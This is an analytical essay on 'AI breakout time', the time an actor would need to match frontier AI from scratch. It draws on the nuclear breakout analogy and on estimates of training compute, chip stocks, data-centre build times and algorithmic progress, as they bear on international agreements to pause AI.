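# AI Breakout Time: How Long It Would Take to Match the Frontier from Scratch

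## What breakout time means for AI

AI breakout time is an estimate of how long a company, state, or other actor would need to build an AI system that matches the best existing ones, starting without a copy of any of them. It matters most for proposals to pause or limit AI development. If a government broke an agreement to do so, or had never joined it, its breakout time would be roughly how long the others had to notice and respond. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where analysts have used it for long enough to find its faults.

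### The nuclear original

In nuclear policy, breakout time usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. For uranium, this means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 to about 90%, compared with less than 5% in typical reactor fuel. Centrifuges do this by spinning uranium gas at high speed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the time depends on how much enrichment capacity the state has, how much uranium it feeds in and how enriched that uranium already is. The amount treated as enough for one bomb is a convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which a bomb becomes a possibility.

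The best-known use of the figure is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) puts Iran's breakout time before the negotiations at two to three months. The deal capped Iran's stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%, and for ten years it allowed enrichment on only 5,060 first-generation centrifuges. Together these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time to about 12 months. The White House's outline of the terms, published in April 2015, gave "a breakout timeline of at least 1 year" as the purpose of the enrichment limits. The final text contains no such requirement, as the Congressional Research Service's 2022 edition of the same briefing points out. Negotiators chose the breakout time first and worked backwards to the number of centrifuges. According to Jon Wolfsthal, who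 served on President Obama's National Security Council, they chose a year so that other countries could organise a response.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. By March 2022, the US government's estimate of Iran's breakout time had fallen to as little as one week.

A breakout time of a week did not mean that Iran could have a bomb in a week, because breakout time covers only producing the material. A weapon also needs a metal core, a detonation system and some means of delivery. When the negotiations ended, US intelligence thought this other work would take Iran about a year, though Iran could do it in parallel with enrichment. The one-year breakout estimate also assumed that Iran would use the facilities it had declared to inspectors, although the US government had long thought it more likely to use secret ones. State Department officials told the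 Congressional Research Service that a return to full compliance would no longer restore the whole year, because Iran had learned how to run better centrifuges and the limits could not undo that. All of these problems have counterparts in AI.

### How developers make a frontier model

The frontier is the highest level of capability any AI system has reached, including unreleased systems. Building a model at that level takes specialised chips, a great deal of data, and staff who know how to use both. Before the main training run, researchers choose the model's design, data mix and training settings through many smaller experiments, plenty of which fail.

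The main run starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, the software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A frontier model has hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. The developer then trains the model in more specific skills, for instance by showing it good answers or by rewarding it when it solves a mathematics problem or gets a program to run. The result is a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating any of this work, so a breakout estimate has to exclude stolen or leaked weights.

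Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. They often count chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would give the same processing performance. Real training runs never reach a chip's advertised speed, since chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The share they do reach is the utilisation. These quantities fit together simply:

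training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a long halt to AI development, proposes a treaty that would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Such a group cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform almost 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so 16 of them at 50% utilisation perform about 1.6 × 10^16 a second and would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was close to the frontier when it appeared in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 400 times as much.

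The equation covers only the final training run. It leaves out the months of experiments and the wait for chips, and it assumes that somebody knows how to make the run work.

### Four choices behind every figure

The Arms Control Association observes that every country has a nuclear breakout time, including countries with no interest in a bomb. Likewise, every company and state has an AI breakout time. It depends on who the actor is, what it starts with, what level it has to reach, and when the measurement starts and ends, so a number given without these details means little.

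Breakout time depends on which actor is trying to catch up. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped, they think the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years. These are rough judgements, but even if they are far off, a pause that looks much too short against one rival may be long enough against everyone else.

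The actor's starting resources can matter even more. The same authors worry that a country which already had AI chips might be able to break an agreement quickly. If the world had instead dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, they think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats a case between these extremes as representative, in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets hold of enough chips. That state may still need a data centre to house them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest plan for one drawing a gigawatt of power allows 12 months.

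The starting position should include knowledge too. "From scratch" rules out the weights of a frontier model, but it leaves open whether the actor may read published research, begin from an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An actor allowed all three has a large head start. Denying it all three gives a cleaner thought experiment but describes hardly any real actor, since the papers and open models are already public.

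In the 16-chip example, raising the target from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the draft treaty would forbid training altogether, increases the time needed from 7.3 days to two years. With 1,600 chips at the same utilisation, the higher target would take about a week. Targets based on what a system can do, such as "equal to the best current model" or "able to automate AI research", are closer to what people care about, but they are hard to convert into FLOP.

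Breakout time also depends on when the clock starts and stops. It might start when a government decides to go ahead, when the first chips arrive, or when the training run begins. The 7.3 days start with the training run, when the chips are already installed and the software is ready. The clock might stop when the model finishes training, or only once its owner has put it to some use. It can also stop much earlier, when a state has only one of the ingredients, as nuclear breakout time does. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the same institute, lists questions of this kind under the heading "compute breakout time", such as how long China or North Korea would need to produce an H100-class chip, or how long a state would need to build a secret data centre. Quoting such a figure as the time to a finished model repeats the mistake that people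 made about Iran's one week.

Breakout time is most useful for estimating how fast someone could match the frontier when it is measured from the decision to build a system until that system exists, with the target fixed at the frontier on the day of the decision. The actor and its starting resources have to vary from case to case.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

People often say that one developer or country is some number of months "behind" another in AI. This can mean at least four different things.

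| Quantity | Starting point | End point | What the leader does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time from scratch | An actor without frontier weights, and perhaps without chips or staff | The frontier as it stood at the start | Makes no difference to the target |
| Catch-up time | A follower already near the frontier, with its own models, staff and chips | The level at which the leader stopped | Stands still |
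| Calendar lag | The date when the leader had the follower's present capability | Today | Keeps advancing |
| Time from a permitted level to a dangerous one | The most capable system that an agreement allows | A system that could do catastrophic harm | Keeps to the agreement |

Calendar lag is the only one of the four that measures the past, and it is the easiest to observe. It is the number of months since the leader's model could first do what the follower's model can do now. A follower six months behind could need more than six months to draw level if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to others. In the model, once the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn from it as the gap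 closes, and has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research.

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan took both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to them, so the example isn't evidence that catching up takes a year. When Gan gives the follower as much computing power as the leader but keeps it six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. The same lag can therefore go with a catch-up time twice as long or somewhat shorter, depending on how the follower has been keeping pace.

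Catch-up time is also a poor guide to how long an actor starting from scratch would need. The follower already has a trained team, working software and a recent model of its own, all of which a newcomer would have to acquire. With the same target and similar resources, the newcomer would probably need longer. How much longer depends mostly on how much it can buy, copy or download.

Many writers on AI treaties use "breakout" to mean the time it takes to get from a permitted level to a dangerous one. Barnett and Scher define breakout time as the time a country would need "to develop dangerous AI capabilities or do certain AI activities", probably in violation of an agreement or of monitoring. Scher and colleagues define it more narrowly, as the time from when a group starts trying to create a superintelligence (an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it succeeds.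 Proposals for a pause that would keep a breakout time of two to three years also measure the time to reach a dangerous level.

The time needed to build a superintelligence is much harder to estimate than the time to match the frontier. Frontier models already exist, so there is a known example of how much computing power, labour and time was enough to build one, but nobody has built a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get there from the current frontier.

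The two measures also apply to different countries. A country that helped negotiate a pause at the frontier and holds frontier weights has a breakout time to the frontier of zero, so the relevant measure is how quickly it could go further. A country outside the agreement without such weights would first have to match the frontier and then cover the same remaining distance, unless it found a shortcut. The time it would need to match the frontier from scratch is extra warning time.

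### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it breaks

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that compare AI to nuclear weapons. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that governments do not agree on how dangerous it is. These are good reasons to doubt that a copy of the IAEA would work for AI, but they are weaker objections to borrowing the concept of breakout time, which mainly requires a slow and necessary step whose progress outsiders can observe. Hatz similarly argues that nuclear concepts can help people think precisely about AI even where the two technologies differ, and sometimes because they differ.

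Chips are the best candidate for the slow step. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips the way governments treat enriched uranium, because both are hard to make and more of either means more of what people fear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips, like nuclear material, are expensive and countable and come from a concentrated supply chain. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. China has a growing supply chain of its own, so this could change. For now, if an actor had to make its own chips, the work would be slow and hard to hide.

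Most plausible actors wouldn't have to start from scratch, because AI chips are already in data centres around the world. The Iran deal restricted one country's enrichment programme, and inspectors could count its declared centrifuges. AI chips are more widely spread, and they aren't radioactive, so border detectors won't pick them up. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding a site with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A large training project would still be hard to hide. But an estimate that counts only declared chips leaves out any secret ones, as would an estimate for Iran that counted only declared centrifuges.

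Even a perfect count of chips would be less useful for estimating breakout time than a count of centrifuges is. Uranium breakout time depends almost entirely on the number of centrifuges, their efficiency and the size of the stockpile, yet estimates for Iran in June 2020 still ranged from three to six months, partly because outsiders knew little about how well its newer centrifuges worked. AI breakout time also depends on training methods, data and the skill of the staff, which inspectors can't count. Honest estimates for AI would therefore probably have much wider ranges.

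Unlike enriched uranium, a capable AI model can also help to make more of its kind, by writing training code, running experiments and suggesting what to try next. In Gan's model, a developer at full speed takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms top human experts in every domain. About 15 of those months go on the first half of the capability scale and only three on the second. The exact split depends on Gan's assumptions, including that research goes ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom for the same computing power. The scale is also invented, so its halfway mark has no independent meaning. But it is plausible that progress speeds up as AI becomes more capable, which implies that allowing slightly more capable models under a pause could remove a large part of the warning time.

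Uranium enrichment also progresses faster near the end. Enriching to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach 90%, so Iran's stock of 20% material greatly shortened its breakout time. Analysts can calculate this effect in advance from the physics of enrichment, but they have no comparable way to calculate how much a given model will speed up work on its successor.

Finally, the AI frontier keeps moving, whereas the nuclear target is still the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 it was in 2015. If an actor needs a year to match today's best system and nobody else pauses, the leaders will have advanced for another year by the time it succeeds. A pause would hold the frontier still, but matching it could keep getting easier. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year as methods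 improve. If that trend somehow continued through a two-year pause, matching the frozen frontier would take a ninth as much computing power at the end as at the beginning.

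## Evidence on computing power: how much is needed and how fast it can be assembled

Most developers keep the training compute of their frontier models secret, so nearly every public figure is an outsider's estimate. In December 2026, Anthropic revealed that outsiders had been overestimating the compute used to train its models. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The models below 10^26 included some that advanced the frontier. The operation counts cover the later stages of training as well as pretraining, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day by Anthropic's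 chief science officer, shows a curve of how well the company's successive models predict text after pretraining.

### What a frontier model takes to train

Anthropic has disclosed an upper limit on training compute for most of its models, but no exact figures. Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, may be an exception to that limit. Anthropic also has three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's internal tests, according to a second Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The frontier includes unreleased systems, so its training compute remains unknown.

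The highest outside estimate of training compute for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The estimate comes from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI and republished by the statistics site Our World in Data. The database has no compute figure for about half of its 1,102 notable models, including many of the newest leading ones.

A reasonable target for matching the frontier is therefore between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. At 40% utilisation, 29,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Matching the GPT-6 Astra estimate in the same time would take about 270,000 H100s.

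Epoch AI uses a developer's own figure where there is one. Otherwise, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains, it works from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran, or it counts the arithmetic that training required. A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

where the active parameters are the weights the model uses for each fragment of text, and the tokens are the fragments it trains on. Outsiders usually have to guess several of these inputs, and the errors multiply.

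One of Vladimir Nesov's published estimates shows how this can go wrong. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations, which follows by the rule of thumb from the assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. After the disclosure, in a reply to backslashN, Nesov changed the guesses to 450 billion and 60. Those give 7 × 10^25 operations, less than a quarter as many, although neither input changed by more than a factor of two. Nesov had also assumed that chips serving the model to customers reached 60–70% utilisation. At lower utilisation, each answer costs more to produce, so the same price and profit margin imply a smaller model.

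Number formats also cause confusion. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI's database doesn't adjust for this. The old estimate assumed that Anthropic used 8-bit arithmetic, but Nesov now thinks it used 16-bit. As a result, although Nesov's operation count fell by three quarters, the estimate of chips needed fell only by half, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Estimating breakout time requires the number of chips, so the estimate should use the same number format for the training run and for chip speed.

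The correction may not apply to other companies. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家. A newcomer without Anthropic's methods might need well over 10^26 operations to match the same model. The final training run is also only part of the cost. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

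### How many chips there are and who has them

In January 2026 the world's AI chips added up to more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI infers this total from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and news coverage. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

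Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. An estimated 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This estimate, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise in *The Epoch Brief*, is based on customs records and data on domestic production.

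By spring 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of the world total had reached 20 million H100-equivalents, so the other 18% is still 3.6 million. This would be enough for more than a hundred 100-day runs of 10^26 operations, although the chips belong to many owners in many countries.

The most detailed estimate for China, from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026), is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

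| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Company filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation from reported cases |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and Epoch AI data |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation from known projects and tenders |

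ChinaTalk also commissioned a separate estimate based on what Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, which produced nearly the same number. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, though both estimates have wide margins of error. The smuggling figure is especially uncertain. ChinaTalk raised its central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of one alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI puts the total smuggled through 2025 at 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

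More than a third of China's 2.8 million chips are in other countries, where a host government could cut off access if China broke an agreement. The delay in communicating with these chips seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using them for large training runs, since a run inside a single foreign data centre hardly depends on the connection to China. ChinaTalk thinks it probably would. But if other governments oppose the breakout, it is safer to count only the 1.8 million chips inside China.

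Even 1.8 million H100-equivalents is about 60 times what a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations needs. China's main difficulty would be gathering enough good chips in one place and taking them away from other work. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, so counting the chips in H100-equivalents probably overstates their usefulness for training.

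If foreign supplies stopped, China's stock of computing power would grow slowly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, partly because it lacks the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Legal exports could increase China's stock much faster. In one scenario from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the United States exports three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so this would roughly double the compute available to China.

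### How long it takes to get chips running in one place

An actor without enough chips has to rent them, buy them or, at larger scales, build data centers to house them. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how the wait for computing power grows with the size of the investment.

| What the actor has to do | Investment | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
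| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expand an existing chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These judgements come from a handful of projects and suggest that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 29,000 H100s needed to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days would cost about $900 million, near the top of the range where an actor can simply buy chips. The 270,000 H100s needed for the GPT-6 Astra estimate would cost more than $8 billion and require a large new site. Uncertainty about how much compute is needed could therefore change the wait by a year or more.

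The number of chips needed also determines which of Epoch AI's construction times is relevant, the four months taken by the fastest build so far or the 12 months planned for a gigawatt site. The fastest build was xAI's Colossus, which held more than 100,000 H100s and took 122 days. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10,200 watts, according to Berg and Ho (2025), *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* With 10% added for cooling and other overheads, 29,000 H100s draw about 40 megawatts and 270,000 draw about 380 megawatts, so neither run needs a gigawatt site. An actor that built something like Colossus could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days, so construction would take much longer than training.

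Four months is a record, though, and one to two years is more usual. Across the large sites Epoch AI tracked, some of them unfinished, the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure is xAI's projection for Colossus 2.

These times are partly measured and partly inferred. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from satellite images or permits. If it has no direct evidence of when a site began operating, it assumes this happened 150 days after the roof was completed, provided that cooling and power equipment are in place. It estimates the site's power from the cooling equipment, and estimates based on specifications alone can be off by a factor of two. The times also begin only at groundbreaking or when a permit is obtained. Breakout time begins when the actor decides to start, so it must also include finding a site, securing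 electricity and ordering chips, unless the actor has already done these things.

An actor that already controls a large site can skip all of this. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month in December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the site could do 10^26 FLOP in about six days. Epoch AI also estimates that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

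### Why very long runs may be inefficient

An actor with few chips could compensate by training for longer. About 11,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in nine months, and about 4,000 could do so in two years. The smaller cluster would also be easier to hide. However, Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money.

The argument concerns a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. If it waits before buying chips and starting, it gets better chips for its money and better training methods, but it has less time to use them. Suppose the amount of useful training that a dollar buys per day grows at a continuous rate g per year. A run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T then achieves an amount of training proportional to

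e^(g × S) × (T − S)

This is greatest when the run lasts 1/g years, where g is the combined growth rate of chip price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that the first improves 1.35-fold a year and the second threefold. This gives g = ln(1.35) + ln(3) = 1.40, so the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

At these rates, a one-month delay makes each remaining day of training about 12% more productive. A developer planning a 12-month run would lose a twelfth of its time but still get about 3% more training done, while one planning a four-month run would lose a quarter of its time and get 16% less done.

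Epoch AI's original 2022 analysis put the limit on the length of a training run at just under 15 months. Nearly all of the change since then comes from the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, which rose from about 1.7-fold a year to threefold. The limit is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of a rate that nobody can measure directly. In a sample of 38 large language models, training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the current limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

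*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a student project from a 2023 programme run with Epoch AI, tested whether developers behave as the argument assumes. Of the 746 training runs it started with, 95 had enough information to use. The longest lasted six months, which is consistent with every version of the proposed limit on run length except a 5.4-month one that also assumed growing budgets.

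The data did not show the assumed behaviour. On average, the developers used chips that were two and a half years old, which gave them about half the computing power they could have bought. If developers had been waiting for better chips, those who planned shorter runs should have tended to have them, but they did not. Researchers who replied to the project's questions said they hardly thought about delaying runs to get better hardware.

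There are good reasons why developers might not choose the length of their training runs as the model predicts. New chips arrive in jumps every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months often gains nothing. Developers can also keep using their chips after the run, which makes it worthwhile to buy many of them and finish sooner. The project concluded, with more than 95% confidence, that the model did not describe how researchers had chosen the length of their runs, although its upper limits remained plausible.

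The data are old and mostly describe much smaller training runs. Even the project's analysis of large runs used a cutoff of 10^20 FLOP, a millionth of the compute discussed here. A company spending billions may plan more carefully. Still, the evidence gives little reason to treat nine months as a firm limit, even for ordinary developers.

It is a worse guide for an actor whose chip supply is frozen. Such an actor already has all the chips it is going to get, so the only reason to wait is that training methods might improve. It also wants to reach a fixed target as soon as possible, which is a different aim from doing the most training before a deadline. If its run would take L years starting today and it waits W years first, it finishes after

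W + L × e^(−g × W)

years, where g now includes only algorithmic progress. The threshold is again 1/g. An actor whose run would take longer than this should wait until it no longer would, and any other actor should start immediately.

If methods improve threefold a year, the threshold is 10.9 months. An actor whose chips would need 24 months with today's methods should wait 8.6 months before starting, and would finish 19.5 months from now. But a pause could slow research on methods or keep its results secret. If the rate g were half as high, the threshold would be almost 22 months, and waiting would save the same actor only a few days. If methods did not improve at all, the actor should start at once, however long the run. An agreement that freezes both chips and methods therefore removes the reason for the nine-month limit, and inspectors could not treat a two-year run time as evidence that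 a small cluster was harmless.

A developer can start training while methods are still improving, save the partly trained model, and continue later with better methods or more chips, though some improvements require starting again. Nesov infers from the published training curves that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue training older models in this way.

### What a national project could assemble

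At the other extreme, a government might take over its country's AI chips. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 how much computing power the United States could gather this way by the end of 2027. They projected Nvidia's revenue forward and assumed that the American share of the world's compute would stay the same. They arrived at about 27 million H100-equivalents, which they said could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days.

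Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 operations is lower and seems better. With 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, which they assume elsewhere in the analysis, 27 million H100s would perform 1.9 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. They also checked the figure against a budget. Spending the same share of GDP as the United States did at the peak of the Apollo programme, about $244 billion a year, would buy enough chips over three years for 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

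Later data suggest that the chips are arriving sooner than Berg and Ho expected. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 would become about 39 million by January 2027. If 72% of them were in the United States, the country would have 28 million, about a year earlier than Berg and Ho projected. Another year of the same growth would bring the American total to more than 70 million, enough for about 5 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. This rough extrapolation counts every chip sold, including any that have since failed.

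The electricity estimate seems less reliable. Berg and Ho thought that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, slightly more than the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant. They lowered that figure to account for 40% utilisation, but chips that spend part of their time waiting for data don't draw 60% less power. By July 2026 the world's AI chips were drawing tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If no single site had enough power, a national project could spread the run over several, but it would then have to move data between them.

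Even the lower estimate of 1.2 × 10^29 operations is more than a hundred times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. In theory, 27 million H100s could perform 10^26 operations in under three hours, but no developer could train a model that fast, because each adjustment to the weights depends on the ones before it and only so many chips can usefully work on each step. Berg and Ho also warn that large increases in scale require experiments and trial runs that take time however many chips are available. They suggest this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and much more human effort to train than expected.

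## Evidence on algorithms and data: what has to be rediscovered or copied

An actor with enough chips also needs a model design, settings that keep a long training run stable, software that coordinates thousands of chips, and suitable data. It can find some of this in published papers and copy some from existing models, but it has to work out the rest for itself. Working out missing methods delays the start of the final training run, but better methods shorten the run because it needs fewer operations.

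### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability with the methods available at a given date. To estimate how fast it improves, researchers need each model's release date, a measure of its capability, and its training compute, which is often secret. Many capability tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models score near 100%.

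The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an Epoch AI study of hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's argument against very long training runs relies on this estimate. The researchers fitted a statistical model of how well each system predicted text, given its training compute and its date, and found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. They assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimate much too high or much too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by one of the study's authors, accepts that the objection may be devastating.

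*The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds a rate of about threefold a year, using a different method. It tracks how much companies charge to run open-weight models of a given ability, then removes the effect of falling hardware prices. This is a useful check, although it measures the cost of running models, not training them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with short-lived tests by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test is

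score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Since many models have scores on several of the same tests, the method can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no test in common.

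Next, they had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. They assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods. Meta trained each family of its Llama models with one recipe in several sizes, so b is the same within a family and the differences in capability give k. The average across three families was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

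e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The value of k is the weak point because it comes from only 12 models. Ho and colleagues got a fourfold, fivefold or twentyfold improvement a year, depending on which of the three families they used, and their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

Estimates based on text prediction also leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the developer rewards a model for solving problems. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss, the standard measure of text prediction, doesn't depend on this stage. Yet reinforcement learning has produced some of the largest recent gains. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, helped about as much as using ten times more pretraining compute. Taking all training into account, Epoch AI guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year,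 with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Most of these studies estimate how fast the best methods improve. Breakout time depends on a slightly different rate, which is how fast the compute needed to match an already achieved capability level falls. The two rates can differ because the first developer to reach a level may have used far more compute than necessary. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates the second rate at several capability levels. The weighted average across levels is a sixtyfold reduction per year, and the median is sixteenfold. The post's author expects about a twentyfold reduction over the next year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 200-fold.

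A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that its result depends mostly on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for weak methods. The commenter expected the result without those models to resemble earlier estimates. This is a good reason not to treat sixtyfold as a steady yearly rate. But an actor trying to match an inefficient frontier model could still make a large one-off saving in compute. The gap between the estimate for GPT-6 Astra and what Anthropic has disclosed about its own models suggests that developers' efficiency may differ several-fold even in the same year.

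These differences become very large over a long pause. The last column of the table shows what fraction of the original compute an actor would need to match a frozen frontier after two years if each rate continued.

| Estimate | What it is based on | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1/8 |
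| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running open-weight models | 3-fold | 1/9 |
| Ho and colleagues | Scores on 38 tests | 6-fold | 1/36 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement, including reinforcement learning | 10-fold | 1/100 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Judgement, for levels already reached | 20-fold | 1/400 |

### Why an actor with few chips gains less

All the rates in the table assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with old and new methods. They compared the LSTM, the standard design for language models until about 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach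 a harder one. Extrapolating to about 10^22 operations, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, they estimated that switching to the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352.

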